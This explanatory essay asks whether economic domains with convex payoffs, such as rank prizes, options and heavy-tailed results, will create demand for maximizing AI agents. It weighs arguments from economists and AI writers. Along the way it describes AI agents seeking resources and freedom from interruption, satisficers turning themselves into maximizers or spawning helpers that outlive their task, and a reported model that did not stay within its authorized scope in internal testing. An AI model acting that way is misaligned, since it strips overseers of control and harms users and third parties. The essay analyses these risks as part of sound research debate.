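# Economic domains with convex payoffs, and whether they create demand for maximizing AI agents

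## What a convex payoff is and three ways it arises

A payoff function relates the quality of a piece of work to its value for whoever pays for it. The payoff is convex when each further gain in quality is worth more than the last, so that a plot of value against quality curves upward. The usual examples are trading, drug discovery, litigation, software security, frontier research and the market for top talent. If the most valuable work in the economy has convex payoffs, buyers of AI systems for that work may want agents that never settle for a good result. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, regard such agents as dangerous. Whether convex payoffs create this demand is open to dispute, partly because people use "convex" to mean several different things.

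A concave payoff also rises with quality, but each gain adds less than the last, much as a second proofreader finds fewer errors than the first. A stepped payoff is flat until quality reaches some standard, jumps there, and then is flat again. Work with a stepped payoff is a bounded task, meaning that quality beyond the standard earns nothing. For example, a correct customs form clears the goods however well it is written. The table gives the value of one more unit of quality at three points on each curve.

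| Payoff | From 1 to 2 | From 10 to 11 | From 100 to 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of quality (concave) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Quality itself (straight line) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of quality (convex) | 3 | 21 | 201 |
| 100 for reaching 11, otherwise 0 (stepped) | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A payoff can keep rising with quality without being convex. Convexity requires each extra unit of quality to add more than the last. With a logarithmic payoff, each extra unit always adds something, but less than the one before, so a buyer eventually finds that the next unit costs more than it brings in. Plenty of work where higher quality is always worth more has this kind of payoff, and it gives a buyer no reason to seek quality without limit.

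Curvature also determines whether unpredictable results help or hurt, so the buyer of a convex payoff can gain from variation in results even if the average result stays the same. *Jensen's Inequality As An Intuition Tool*, a post on an options-trading blog, describes a dice game with an average roll of 7 and a prize equal to the square root of the roll. The average prize is $2.60, less than the $2.65 that the average roll would bring. If the prize were instead the square of the roll of two dice, the average prize would be about 54.8, more than the 49 that the average roll would bring.

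### Value that rises steeply in quality

Convexity arises most simply when value grows faster than quality. One formula for this is V(q) = a·q^β, where q is quality, a is a constant and β is greater than 1. With β = 2, work that is twice as good is worth four times as much.

One reason β can exceed 1 is that better products reach more customers. A better song or piece of software is also worth more to each customer, and if both the number of customers and the value to each rise in proportion to quality, total value rises with the square of quality. The standard reference is Sherwin Rosen's 1981 model of "superstars". Perri (2014), in *Substitution and Superstars*, argues that total earnings in that model are convex because more talented performers produce more output. Convex pay per unit of output requires further assumptions, which in Perri's own model are imperfect substitution (several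 lesser performers cannot quite replace a star) and production that may fail. So steep pay at the top does not by itself mean that each unit of work is worth steeply more.

### A prize for rank

A rank payoff rewards beating rivals, whatever the margin. Suppose two rivals deliver work of quality 10.1 and 10.0, and the better one wins $1 million. The winner gets the whole prize for a 1% lead. If the buyer had instead paid $50,000 per unit of quality, the two would have earned $505,000 and $500,000. But raising the winning entry from 10.1 to 15 would not have increased the prize.

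Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, gave the idea its standard form. Each worker's output is q = μ + ε, where μ is skill, which the worker buys at a rising cost, and ε is luck. The winner gets a prize W₁ and the loser W₂, both fixed in advance. The chance that worker j beats worker k is G(μⱼ − μₖ), where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference in their luck, and so a little more skill is worth

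(W₁ − W₂) · g(μⱼ − μₖ),

where g is the density of that difference, in other words how likely a near tie is.

If luck has a single central peak, g rises as a trailing worker catches up and falls once that worker moves ahead, so this payoff is convex for a worker who is behind and concave for one who is ahead. With more rivals, the payoff is convex over a wider range. For example, if ten contestants each have a quality drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a contestant with quality x wins with probability x⁹, which is 39% at 0.90, 63% at 0.95 and 91% at 0.99. Most of the increase in the chance of winning comes in the last tenth of the quality range, though this doesn't make anyone's work worth more to the buyer.

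Lazear and Rosen showed that tournaments need not be wasteful. If workers do not mind risk, competing employers will choose a gap between the prizes that induces the same investment as paying each worker the value of his output. This result depends on the employer being able to adjust the gap. In a patent race or a lawsuit, the law or the market sets the prize, and nobody adjusts it to keep effort in line with social value.

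### An option on an uncertain outcome

The holder of a call option may buy an asset at a fixed strike price but doesn't have to. The payoff is max(0, X − K), where X is the final price of the asset and K is the strike. It is zero up to K and then rises with X, so it is convex, and the holder can't lose more than the price of the option. A research project has a similar payoff if its backer can abandon it when early results are bad.

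Take an X that follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and a strike of 2. The expected payoff is

σ·φ(K/σ) − K·[1 − Φ(K/σ)],

where σ is the standard deviation, φ the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point under it. With σ = 1 this comes to 0.0540 − 0.0455, or about 0.0085. With σ = 2 it is 0.4839 − 0.3173, or about 0.167. The expected payoff has risen almost twentyfold, and the average outcome is still 0. The chance of passing 2 went up about sevenfold, from 2.3% to 15.9%, and the average margin above 2, in the cases that passed, went up nearly threefold. To get the same payoff with the old spread, the holder would need to lift the average from 0 to about 1.4.

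The size of that multiple depends heavily on the distant strike. With a strike of 0, doubling the spread only doubles the expected payoff. Higher variance also doesn't always make an option more valuable. *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* (Rasmusen 2007) restates a theorem of Robert Merton's that if an asset becomes riskier because probability moves outward from the middle while the mean stays the same, the value of an option on it never falls, though it may not rise. Other increases in variance can lower the option's value. In one of Rasmusen's examples, an asset is worth 7 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2, so a call with a strike of 11 is worth 0.2. A second asset is worth 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. It has the same mean of 8 and four times the variance, but a call with the same strike is worthless because all the added spread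 is on the downside.

The same limit applies to corporate research. *On the Value of Flexibility in R&D Projects* finds that more uncertainty about the market payoff raises the value of either the whole project or the option within it. More uncertainty about development or market requirements can raise or lower the value of flexibility.

The source of a convex payoff affects what a buyer would want from an AI agent. Where value rises steeply with quality, the buyer wants better work. Where the prize depends on rank, the buyer wants work slightly better than the rival's. Where the payoff is an option, the buyer wants varied attempts and the discipline to drop bad ones, even if the typical attempt gets no better. Real domains mix the three, which is one reason people who argue about them often misunderstand each other.

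### Heavy tails

Discussions of convex payoffs rely heavily on cases where a few drugs, start-ups or traders earn most of the money. A distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme outcomes make up much of the total. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) defines heavy tails formally by how fast the probability of large values falls, which is more slowly than in normal or exponential distributions.

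The best-known heavy tail is the power law, in which the chance of a result larger than x is a/x^ζ. A lower tail exponent ζ means a heavier tail. Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, puts the exponent near 1 for the sizes of cities and firms, around 1.5 for wealth, between 1.5 and 3 for income and at about 3 for daily stock returns. Even with an exponent of 3, a move of ten standard deviations is only 125 times rarer than a move of two, compared with about 10²² times rarer under a normal distribution. For a pure power law, the top 1% get a share of the total equal to 0.01 raised to the power (1 − 1/ζ), or 66% for an exponent of 1.1, 22% for 1.5 and 5% for 3. The variance is infinite when the exponent is below 2, and the mean is also infinite when it is below 1.

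Estimates of these exponents can be unreliable. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, according to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), and the common method of fitting a straight line by least squares can give badly wrong exponents. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not power laws. The lognormal, for example, has a finite mean, variance and higher moments. Past averages can also mislead, because part of the true mean of a power law lies beyond the largest value in any sample, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains. With an exponent of 1.5, about a tenth of the mean comes from outcomes so large that only one draw in a thousand reaches them.

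A convex payoff can produce a heavy tail from ordinary differences in ability. For example, if quality is normally distributed and value is exponential in quality, value is lognormal. But heavy tails can also arise without a convex payoff. Gabaix describes a model in which every firm has the same expected growth rate and volatility, and no firm can shrink below a minimum size. Chance alone then generates a power law in firm size, even though no firm is better than any other. So a lopsided distribution of profits or pay does not establish that the payoff to quality is convex, and several of the best-known statistics in this debate are lopsided distributions of profits or pay.

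A heavy tail does change how to look for winners. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies firms that must ration their experiments among many new ideas. The best plan depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare large successes, which even a small test can detect.

### Maximizing and limited agents

A maximizing agent keeps looking for ways to raise its objective, however high it already is. A limited agent stops at a set target or after a set amount of effort. One kind is the satisficer, which accepts any result above a threshold.

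Alignment researchers worry about maximizers because a written objective is nearly always an approximation of what its author wants. A maximizer searches for extreme results, where the approximation tends to fail, while an agent that stops early seldom reaches those cases. A maximizer also has a motive to acquire more money, more computing power and freedom from interruption, because they would help it raise almost any objective a little further.

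Limits are harder to write than they look. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a satisficer able to modify itself may find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to meet its target. In a commenter's example, Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, which is short of her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expectation to exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

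Other commenters objected that this depends on what the limit applies to. Sally's target applies to the expected number of paperclips, so she would also be content with a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. If the limit applied to the paperclips themselves, so that a tenth was worth nothing to her, she would gain nothing by holding out and would have no reason to change. The post's author replied that an agent with such a limit is simply a maximizer of a bounded function. That is fair as a matter of definition, but for a buyer, an agent indifferent to the tenth paperclip behaves very differently from one that wants every paperclip it can get. Still, the author's point that such an agent may keep checking the paperclips it has is a real worry.

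### Where effort stops

A maximizing agent can still stop working when more work isn't worth the cost. If it chooses effort e to maximize value minus cost, V(e) − C(e), it continues until another unit of effort would add as much cost as value, where V′(e) = C′(e). Suppose value is 100·ln(1 + e) and each unit of effort costs 5. Marginal value is then 100/(1 + e), which falls to 5 at e = 19, so the agent stops there.

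Now suppose value is e², at the same cost of 5 per unit. Marginal value is 2e, which reaches 5 at e = 2.5 and keeps rising, so the point that satisfies the condition is the worst place to stop. The project loses money below 5 units of effort, and beyond that each further unit adds more profit than the one before. The sensible choices are to do nothing or to continue until reaching a limit outside the formula, such as an exhausted budget or a saturated market.

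Costs can restore the stopping point if they rise fast enough. If the cost of effort is e³/3 instead, marginal cost is e², and work on the same convex project stops at e = 2. Diminishing returns in production can also restore it. A payoff that is convex in quality may not be convex in effort, and loose use of the word "convex" is most misleading here. If value is the square of quality and quality is the square root of effort, value is linear in effort. If quality grows only with the logarithm of effort, value eventually flattens and the ordinary stopping point returns. A steep reward for quality therefore removes the stopping point only if quality rises fast enough with effort.

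Lazear and Rosen's tournament can produce both kinds of behaviour. With enough luck in the outcome, each worker invests until C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0), which is an ordinary stopping rule. When luck is small, they note in a footnote, the worker's objective may no longer be concave and a stable pair of investments may not exist. The case of 10.1 against 10.0 shows why. If the better entry always wins, each rival gains by edging past the other until the prize no longer covers the cost, and then one of them does better by dropping out.

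Search for information follows a similar rule. In the model of Moscarini and Smith (2001), a decision maker experiments before committing to an action, and at each moment chooses the intensity of experimentation that equates marginal cost and marginal benefit. That intensity rises with the expected value of the decision, but the search still ends when the decision maker acts or quits. When candidates are drawn one after another, the searcher stops on finding one that meets the reservation value, the result at which the expected gain from another draw equals its cost.

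Disagreement over AI agents in these domains concerns three questions. How convex are the payoffs as a function of effort, not just quality, and over what range? What share of the work that AI systems might do has such payoffs? And do buyers with convex payoffs need maximizing agents, or could they do as well by giving a limited agent a high target, looking at the result, and deciding whether to set a higher one?

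## The case that the best-paid work will demand maximizing agents

The fear that convex payoffs will draw maximizing agents into the economy rests on an argument of five steps.

1. The most valuable work has convex payoffs.
2. In such work, an agent that stops early forgoes most of the value.
3. To capture that value, a buyer has to give the agent an open-ended goal, such as profit or research progress.
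4. Buyers compete with one another, and so do developers, so none of them can afford to leave the value to a rival.
5. Developers will therefore build maximizing agents, and buyers will put them to work, first where most is at stake.

Several writers defend parts of this argument, but none states all of it. They offer the least support for the step from the buyer's payoff to the agent's goal.

### Returns to intelligence

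Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Both claims matter because a payoff that is convex in intelligence may not be convex in spending. Suppose intelligence is q = ln R, where R is resources. If value were e^q, it would equal R, and doubling the spending would double the value. If value grows faster than any exponential in q, for example as e^(q²), it eventually outgrows any fixed power of R. The payoff is then convex in spending too, so returns don't diminish to the point where it would ordinarily make sense to stop.

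Altman draws roughly this conclusion about investment, and sees no reason for its exponential growth to stop in the near future. But he doesn't measure the value curve, and his company depends on that investment. Value to society also isn't the same as the payoff to any one buyer.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a more careful case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He uses "marginal returns to intelligence" to mean how much, and how soon, being smarter helps with a given task, and he thinks these returns are high in biology. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. He points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. (It may also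 suggest that one big discovery brings a scientist more money and better students.) He adds that many discoveries came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

Returns can be high without being convex, and Amodei himself writes of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". Experiments take time, data run short, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow adoption, and physics sets hard limits. He expects intelligence to get around many of these obstacles eventually. Until then, a better research agent is worth a great deal, but each further improvement is worth somewhat less. A buyer should therefore want a very good agent but has no reason to want endless effort from it.

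### What an early stop gives up

The claim about early stopping can hold even if value doesn't curve upward in quality, as long as results have a heavy tail and the firm is free to keep only the best one. Suppose a firm has a list of 100 possible projects and will use only the best result. Results follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, so the chance of a result above x is x^(−1.5). Value is proportional to the result, so a result of 20 is worth twice as much as a result of 10. One agent works down the list and stops at the first result of 10 or more. Another tries all 100 projects.

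Each project has a 3.2% chance of reaching 10. With this distribution, results above any threshold average three times that threshold, so the first agent averages 30 when it succeeds. In 4% of runs it reaches the end of the list without success. The second agent gets the best of n results, which averages about Γ(1/3)·n^(2/3), or about 58 for n = 100, where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(1/3) is about 2.68.

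| | Stops at 10 | No early stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of projects run | 30 | 100 |
| Median best result | 15 | 28 |
| Average best result | 29 | 58 |
| Chance of a result above 100 | 3.0% | 9.5% |

In 44% of runs the two agents finish with the same result, so the extra work is wasted. About 70% of the gap between the averages comes from results above 100, which even the second agent finds in fewer than one run in ten. If the results had a thin tail instead (an exponential distribution with the same chance of passing 10), the averages would be about 13 and 15, and stopping early would make little difference.

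The price of a project matters as much as the tail. The extra 70 projects bring in about 29 in total on average, or 0.41 each. At a price of 0.50 per project, the firm makes a profit of 14 with the agent that stops at 10 and 8 with the one that continues. At a price of 0.05, the profits are 28 and 53. Altman estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which would take the price from 0.50 to 0.05 in one year. That applies only to projects whose main cost is computing, since a cheaper model does little to reduce the cost of, for example, a clinical trial.

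### Agents in place of tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the usual source for the idea that economic pressure favours agents. A tool AI gives answers for people to act on, as Google Maps suggests a route, while an agent AI acts on its own. Branwen argues first from speed. If a person approving trades accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person. He also describes how people playing "advanced chess" with the help of programs at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 were losing games through their own mistakes.

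Branwen also argues that agents learn better, because a system that can act can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. An agent can match a tool by taking no actions, so with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should never do worse. He thinks the agent's advantage probably grows as tasks get harder and more valuable, which is close to saying that the best-paid work will attract agents first. He allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption.

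All of this supports giving AI systems autonomy. Branwen writes that with stock tips "we want a money pump spitting cash at us", but he compares agents with tools, not maximizing agents with limited ones. A trading program that places its own orders, with caps on its positions and daily losses, is an agent in his sense, and it gets the full gain in speed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He defines agentic planning as using a model of the world to pick the actions that score best on some criteria. He thinks it is very useful for selling products, designing experiments or winning wars, especially in new situations that leave little room for trial and error. He also expects demand for agents with long-term objectives, because people will want to automate long tasks such as running a factory. But he warns that people have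 often been wrong to infer that a machine will need the abilities humans use for a task, and he says in a footnote that "unbounded" agents are not his focus.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

If buyers ordered only limited agents, they might still end up with maximizers. That is the upshot of Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Let U be the thing the agent is for, such as the number of paperclips, and suppose the agent accepts any plan that brings the expected value of U up to a target. A maximizer of U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes takes another. So, unless others punish maximizers,

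E(U, with a maximizer at work) ≥ E(U, with a satisficer at work).

If the satisficer has found a plan that meets its target, a maximizer starting from the same plan would meet the target too. When the plan is long and complicated and becoming a maximizer is easy, becoming one is the simpler way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless designers have firmly ruled out this change. A commenter pointed out that the satisficer could instead build a separate maximizer to gather resources, and that this helper might keep running after the satisficer had finished.

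As with Sally's paperclips, much depends on what the target applies to. Some commenters defined a satisficer differently, for example as an agent that goes through its options in some order and takes the first that is good enough. Such an agent builds a maximizer only if that option comes up before any other that is good enough. Another commenter's satisficer stops searching when the next improvement isn't worth the effort of finding it.

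Even on Armstrong's definition, the inequality gives a satisficer no reason to change if its present plan already meets the target. The incentive appears when the target is hard to reach, and buyers with heavy-tailed payoffs have reason to set hard targets. In the example above, an agent that must achieve an average of 50 with the same 100 projects has to refuse any result below about 28 and run about 73 projects. It still stops early, but it now behaves much more like the agent with no early stop, and it would gain more from a shortcut to a better searcher. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) extends the idea to tools, with what Armstrong calls a somewhat weaker argument. A tool that looks for the best plan using its owner's resources may find that the most effective resource is the tool itself, and recommend a plan in which it acts as an agent.

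### Pressure from rivals

For the best-paid work to demand maximizing agents, competition has to turn their advantage into a necessity. In his report, Carlsmith describes how a developer may accept extra risk to protect an insecure lead. Its rivals then have a reason to accept more risk too, and so on until each must either go along or drop out. He notes that this doesn't always happen. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety, perhaps because regulation and legal liability have set a higher minimum standard.

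Carlsmith returned to competition in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, which assumes that developers can already give AI systems whatever goals they like and asks whether some goals are a handicap in themselves. He thinks the hopeful view, the "strategy-stealing assumption", may well be false. The term comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and the assumption is that an agent with good values can gather resources exactly as a ruthless rival would, and differ only in how it uses them at the end. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" agent that cares only about growing as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which an agent that wanted the galaxy for something else would not do.

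Carlsmith's distinction between two kinds of contest bears on the market for AI agents. In an arms race, everyone would prefer to spend less and so gains from an agreement, but a rival that wants growth for its own sake gains nothing from agreeing to slow down. Firms that would all rather use limited agents could therefore support a common rule, but a competitor that wanted growth above all else would have to be forced to follow it. However, Carlsmith is talking about the very long-term future and calls his talk abstract. His race between galaxies leaves out the courts, insurers and customers that ordinary firms answer to.

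### What developers describe selling

Altman and Amodei both expect to sell agents whose tasks have an end. Altman's software engineer of the near future does tasks "up to a couple of days long", needs a lot of supervision and doesn't have the biggest new ideas. The large effects he describes come from imagining a million such workers. Amodei's much more capable system takes on assignments lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. Supporters of the worry say that demand is pushing further. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the push for agents to business sense and users' wishes, and adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. These statements are good evidence that customers want agents that work for longer with less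 help, but they are second hand and only weak evidence that customers want agents with no stopping point.

### From the buyer's payoff to the agent's goal

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a buyer with a convex payoff has to give the agent an open-ended goal. The buyer can want ever better results and still give each agent a limited task. In the example, even the agent with no early stop was limited, because its list ended at 100 projects. The firm could have gotten the same average of 58 by giving 100 agents one project each and picking the best result itself.

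Carlsmith makes a related point about the planning a chief executive does. One system could propose plans, another could predict their effect on earnings, a third could judge whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. The combination would pursue earnings although no single part does. Dividing the work this way would not make the system safe, since the combination is itself an agent, but it would give people places to check the work and interrupt it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions more generally whether the goal-directedness that buyers reward is the kind that makes AI dangerous.

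The claim is more plausible where a buyer can't divide the work or judge it halfway through, or where pausing to judge it is too expensive. Fast trading fits this description, and a long research programme might too if each experiment depends on the last. Even then, the buyer can easily set a budget or an end date. But that limit may not hold, because a very high target makes Armstrong's shortcut more attractive, and the buyer could end up with a maximizer without ordering one.

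## The case that buyers will prefer limited agents

There are two separate arguments that buyers would choose limited agents even for their most valuable work. Katja Grace argues that an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal to the end harms the person who set it to work. Several computer scientists argue that extra ability soon stops improving results, so an agent that keeps trying to do better gains its buyer little.

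### Harm to the buyer

Grace argues that if maximizers are as hard to use safely as alignment researchers fear, they will also cause smaller harms to their own users, who will then want less goal-directed agents. She concludes that the most profitable degree of goal-directedness is probably well short of the maximum.

No physical machine can maximize perfectly, because the computation is intractable, so Grace calls machines that push towards a goal without fully maximizing "pseudo-agents". They range from a simple thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

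Grace's "weak pseudo-agents" make a desired outcome much more likely, but they don't search for novel ways to achieve it or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house or run a social media account, and nothing in it would push it to become a more coherent agent. Buyers like goal-directed systems because they save a person from working out each step, and a weak pseudo-agent provides part of that benefit. Grace accepts that a maximizer would provide more of it, but with more side effects. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

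In a made-up example, g measures how far an agent goes in pursuit of its goal, on a scale from 0 to 20. The user gains 20·g but loses g² to side effects, which also cause other people to lose g².

| g | Gain to user | Harm to user | Harm to others | User's net gain | Everyone's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | −400 |

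The user's net gain peaks at g = 10, half the level of the most relentless agent on offer. The best level for everyone together is g = 5, and at g = 10 the agent does no good on balance. Grace acknowledges this gap and expects the market to settle on more agency than is socially optimal, since some of the harm falls on other people, but she sees no reason to expect a very high level of agency.

Her argument can still hold when the payoff is convex, but only if the harm to the user curves upward more sharply than the gain. If the gain were g² and the harm g³/15, the user's net gain would still peak at g = 10. With a gain of 2g² and the original harm of g², the user would want the most extreme agent available.

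How much the user can lose also matters. Suppose the harm is a g² in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the user 10,000, so the expected harm is still g². A firm with assets of only 1,000 can't lose more than that, which cuts its expected loss to g²/10. The firm now does best at g = 20, and its creditors or victims bear the rest of the loss. Grace's argument therefore applies better to a large bank than to a start-up with few assets.

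Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy much as electricity did, expect poorly controlled AI to be "too error prone to make business sense". A reply on LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that developers in a race may accept errors for the sake of speed. It adds that even a model that rarely makes errors can be dangerous, because a single error may be enough. The example of the thinly capitalized firm supports the objection. Frequent small errors drive customers away, but the risk of a rare disaster may not affect anyone's purchasing decision until the disaster happens.

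### Objectives that nobody has yet achieved

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, define a goal-directed system by its behaviour, as one that fairly reliably achieves some objective. They agree with Grace that a system could drive a car without being dangerous. But if all of humanity has so far failed to achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find a route that people haven't found. They think most such routes include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Safe routes should exist too, but researchers don't yet know how to make a system keep to them for hard enough objectives.

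Competition can make objectives harder to achieve. Jenner and Treutlein imagine an AI system that places advertisements well enough to win an election but isn't dangerous. Once the other party has a similar system, the task becomes winning against an opponent with powerful AI. They accept that people won't knowingly build systems that lead to bad outcomes, but they worry that people may not notice outcomes getting worse, or that control methods may work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

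This reply matters for convex payoffs because some of the best-paid work is doing what nobody has done before, such as discovering a drug, and a machine that only has reflexes won't do that. But a new answer doesn't always require new behaviour. Through actions as ordinary as running a simulation, an agent can propose a molecule that no chemist would have thought of. The reply is more convincing for objectives like winning an election, where success depends on other people.

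### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. A developer gave up sales, at least for a time, because an agent went further than it should, which looks like what Grace predicted.

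The model had not reached customers, so they did not directly force this decision. OpenAI reportedly made it because of its own testing, not a regulator's order. The company may have expected customers to reject an agent that oversteps in their own systems, which would be Grace's mechanism. It may have feared lawsuits or new rules over harm to outsiders, in which case the law, rather than demand, would be limiting the agent. Or its managers may have thought the release would be wrong. The reported reason fits all three motives, so the decision is only weak evidence that buyers' preferences keep agents limited.

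The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This is better evidence of a problem with supply, since a developer can want to sell a limited agent and fail to make one. Grace's argument is about what people will want to buy, and she says she doesn't know what kind of agent current training methods naturally produce.

### Agents that aim at a target range

Some researchers have proposed building the limit into how an agent decides. An aspiration-based agent receives its task as a set of constraints to satisfy, with no score to maximize. For example, the task could require a spacecraft's expected position in a week to be a certain point in space, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km and a speed relative to that point of at most 1 km/h.

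At each step, the agent uses a model of the world to estimate which outcomes would still be reachable after each action, and compares them with its aspiration. It then checks the actions against safety criteria, such as how much they would change the environment or how unusual they are, and chooses at random among those that look fairly safe. After good or bad luck, it may adjust its aspiration for the remaining steps.

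In the earlier example, a firm with 100 possible projects averaged 29 by stopping at the first result of 10 or more, and 58 by running every project. If an agent had only these two plans and was asked for an expected result of 50, it could run every project 72% of the time and stop early otherwise, since 29 + 0.72 × 29 is about 50. A maximizer would always run every project. The buyer gives up 8 on average, but the agent has no reason to look for some stranger plan that averages 500. A target for the average alone would still allow a tiny chance of an enormous result, but the constraints can also cover the spread of outcomes.

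This design would suit a buyer who fears side effects, but it is far from a product. By spring 2024 its developers had a theoretical framework, prototype software and simulations in simple environments, but no clear conclusions. They want programmers to write the decision rule by hand, which rules out using a single large trained network as the whole agent. They have also set aside one objection to satisficers, that the agent could get another system to do the maximizing. The design also doesn't stop a buyer with a convex payoff from raising the aspiration after every success.

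### A ceiling on long-range strategy

The argument that long-range planning has limited benefits doesn't depend on agents doing harm. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, divide work by how soon someone can judge it. A buyer can evaluate software or a bridge design on its own merits, but nobody can assess a strategy for a company or a country with confidence until people have carried it out. Barak and Edelman think AI's advantage will lie in work that buyers can judge on its own, because the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate long-range plans to be worthwhile.

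Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting, where large numerical models do best over days to weeks and their advantage over simpler methods shrinks for longer forecasts. In a strictly chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, a forecast that starts out 32 times more precise stays useful for only ten more days, because 2⁵ = 32, and another ten days would take 32 times more precision again. Barak and Edelman claim only that distant events become unpredictable at some point, beyond which a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They don't claim that economies are chaotic in this strict sense.

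A company that prefers limited agents would hire AI systems as engineers and perhaps as advisers. An AI adviser proposes a decision and explains how it would improve something people can check, such as revenue or market share. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that has no short explanation and would succeed only if the company kept trusting it. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would trust it that much.

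They add that long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. If an agent gets a reward only at the end and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps. They think a company that used only short-horizon AI systems would not fall far behind its rivals, contrary to the case for maximizing agents.

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

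| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

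The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of the largest companies average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

The data support this less well than they seem to. A job that requires several abilities at once will rarely go to someone at the very top in any one of them, even if each ability is valuable. Among chief executives, scores also rise with company size, and pay rises faster. Executives in the middle group of companies score 0.4 points higher than those in the smallest group and earn 371,000 kronor more. Those in the largest group score 0.5 points higher than the middle group and earn 880,000 kronor more. Large companies differ from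 small ones in many other ways, so this doesn't establish that the payoff to ability is convex, but it doesn't look like diminishing returns either. Differences among people also can't show what ability far beyond the human range would be worth.

Commenters on the essay raised other objections. One noted that the argument has to rule out every kind of long-range plan, because an AI system needs only one kind that works. Another pointed out that science depends on long research programmes. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

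### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulating people, and mention the difficulty of convincing a dog to part with a bone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument he makes with Kapoor, Narayanan claims more generally that most tasks aren't like chess, where people fall short because they can't compute enough. He says that in medical research they are limited by missing knowledge, and that in writing the limit is intrinsic to the task.

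Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

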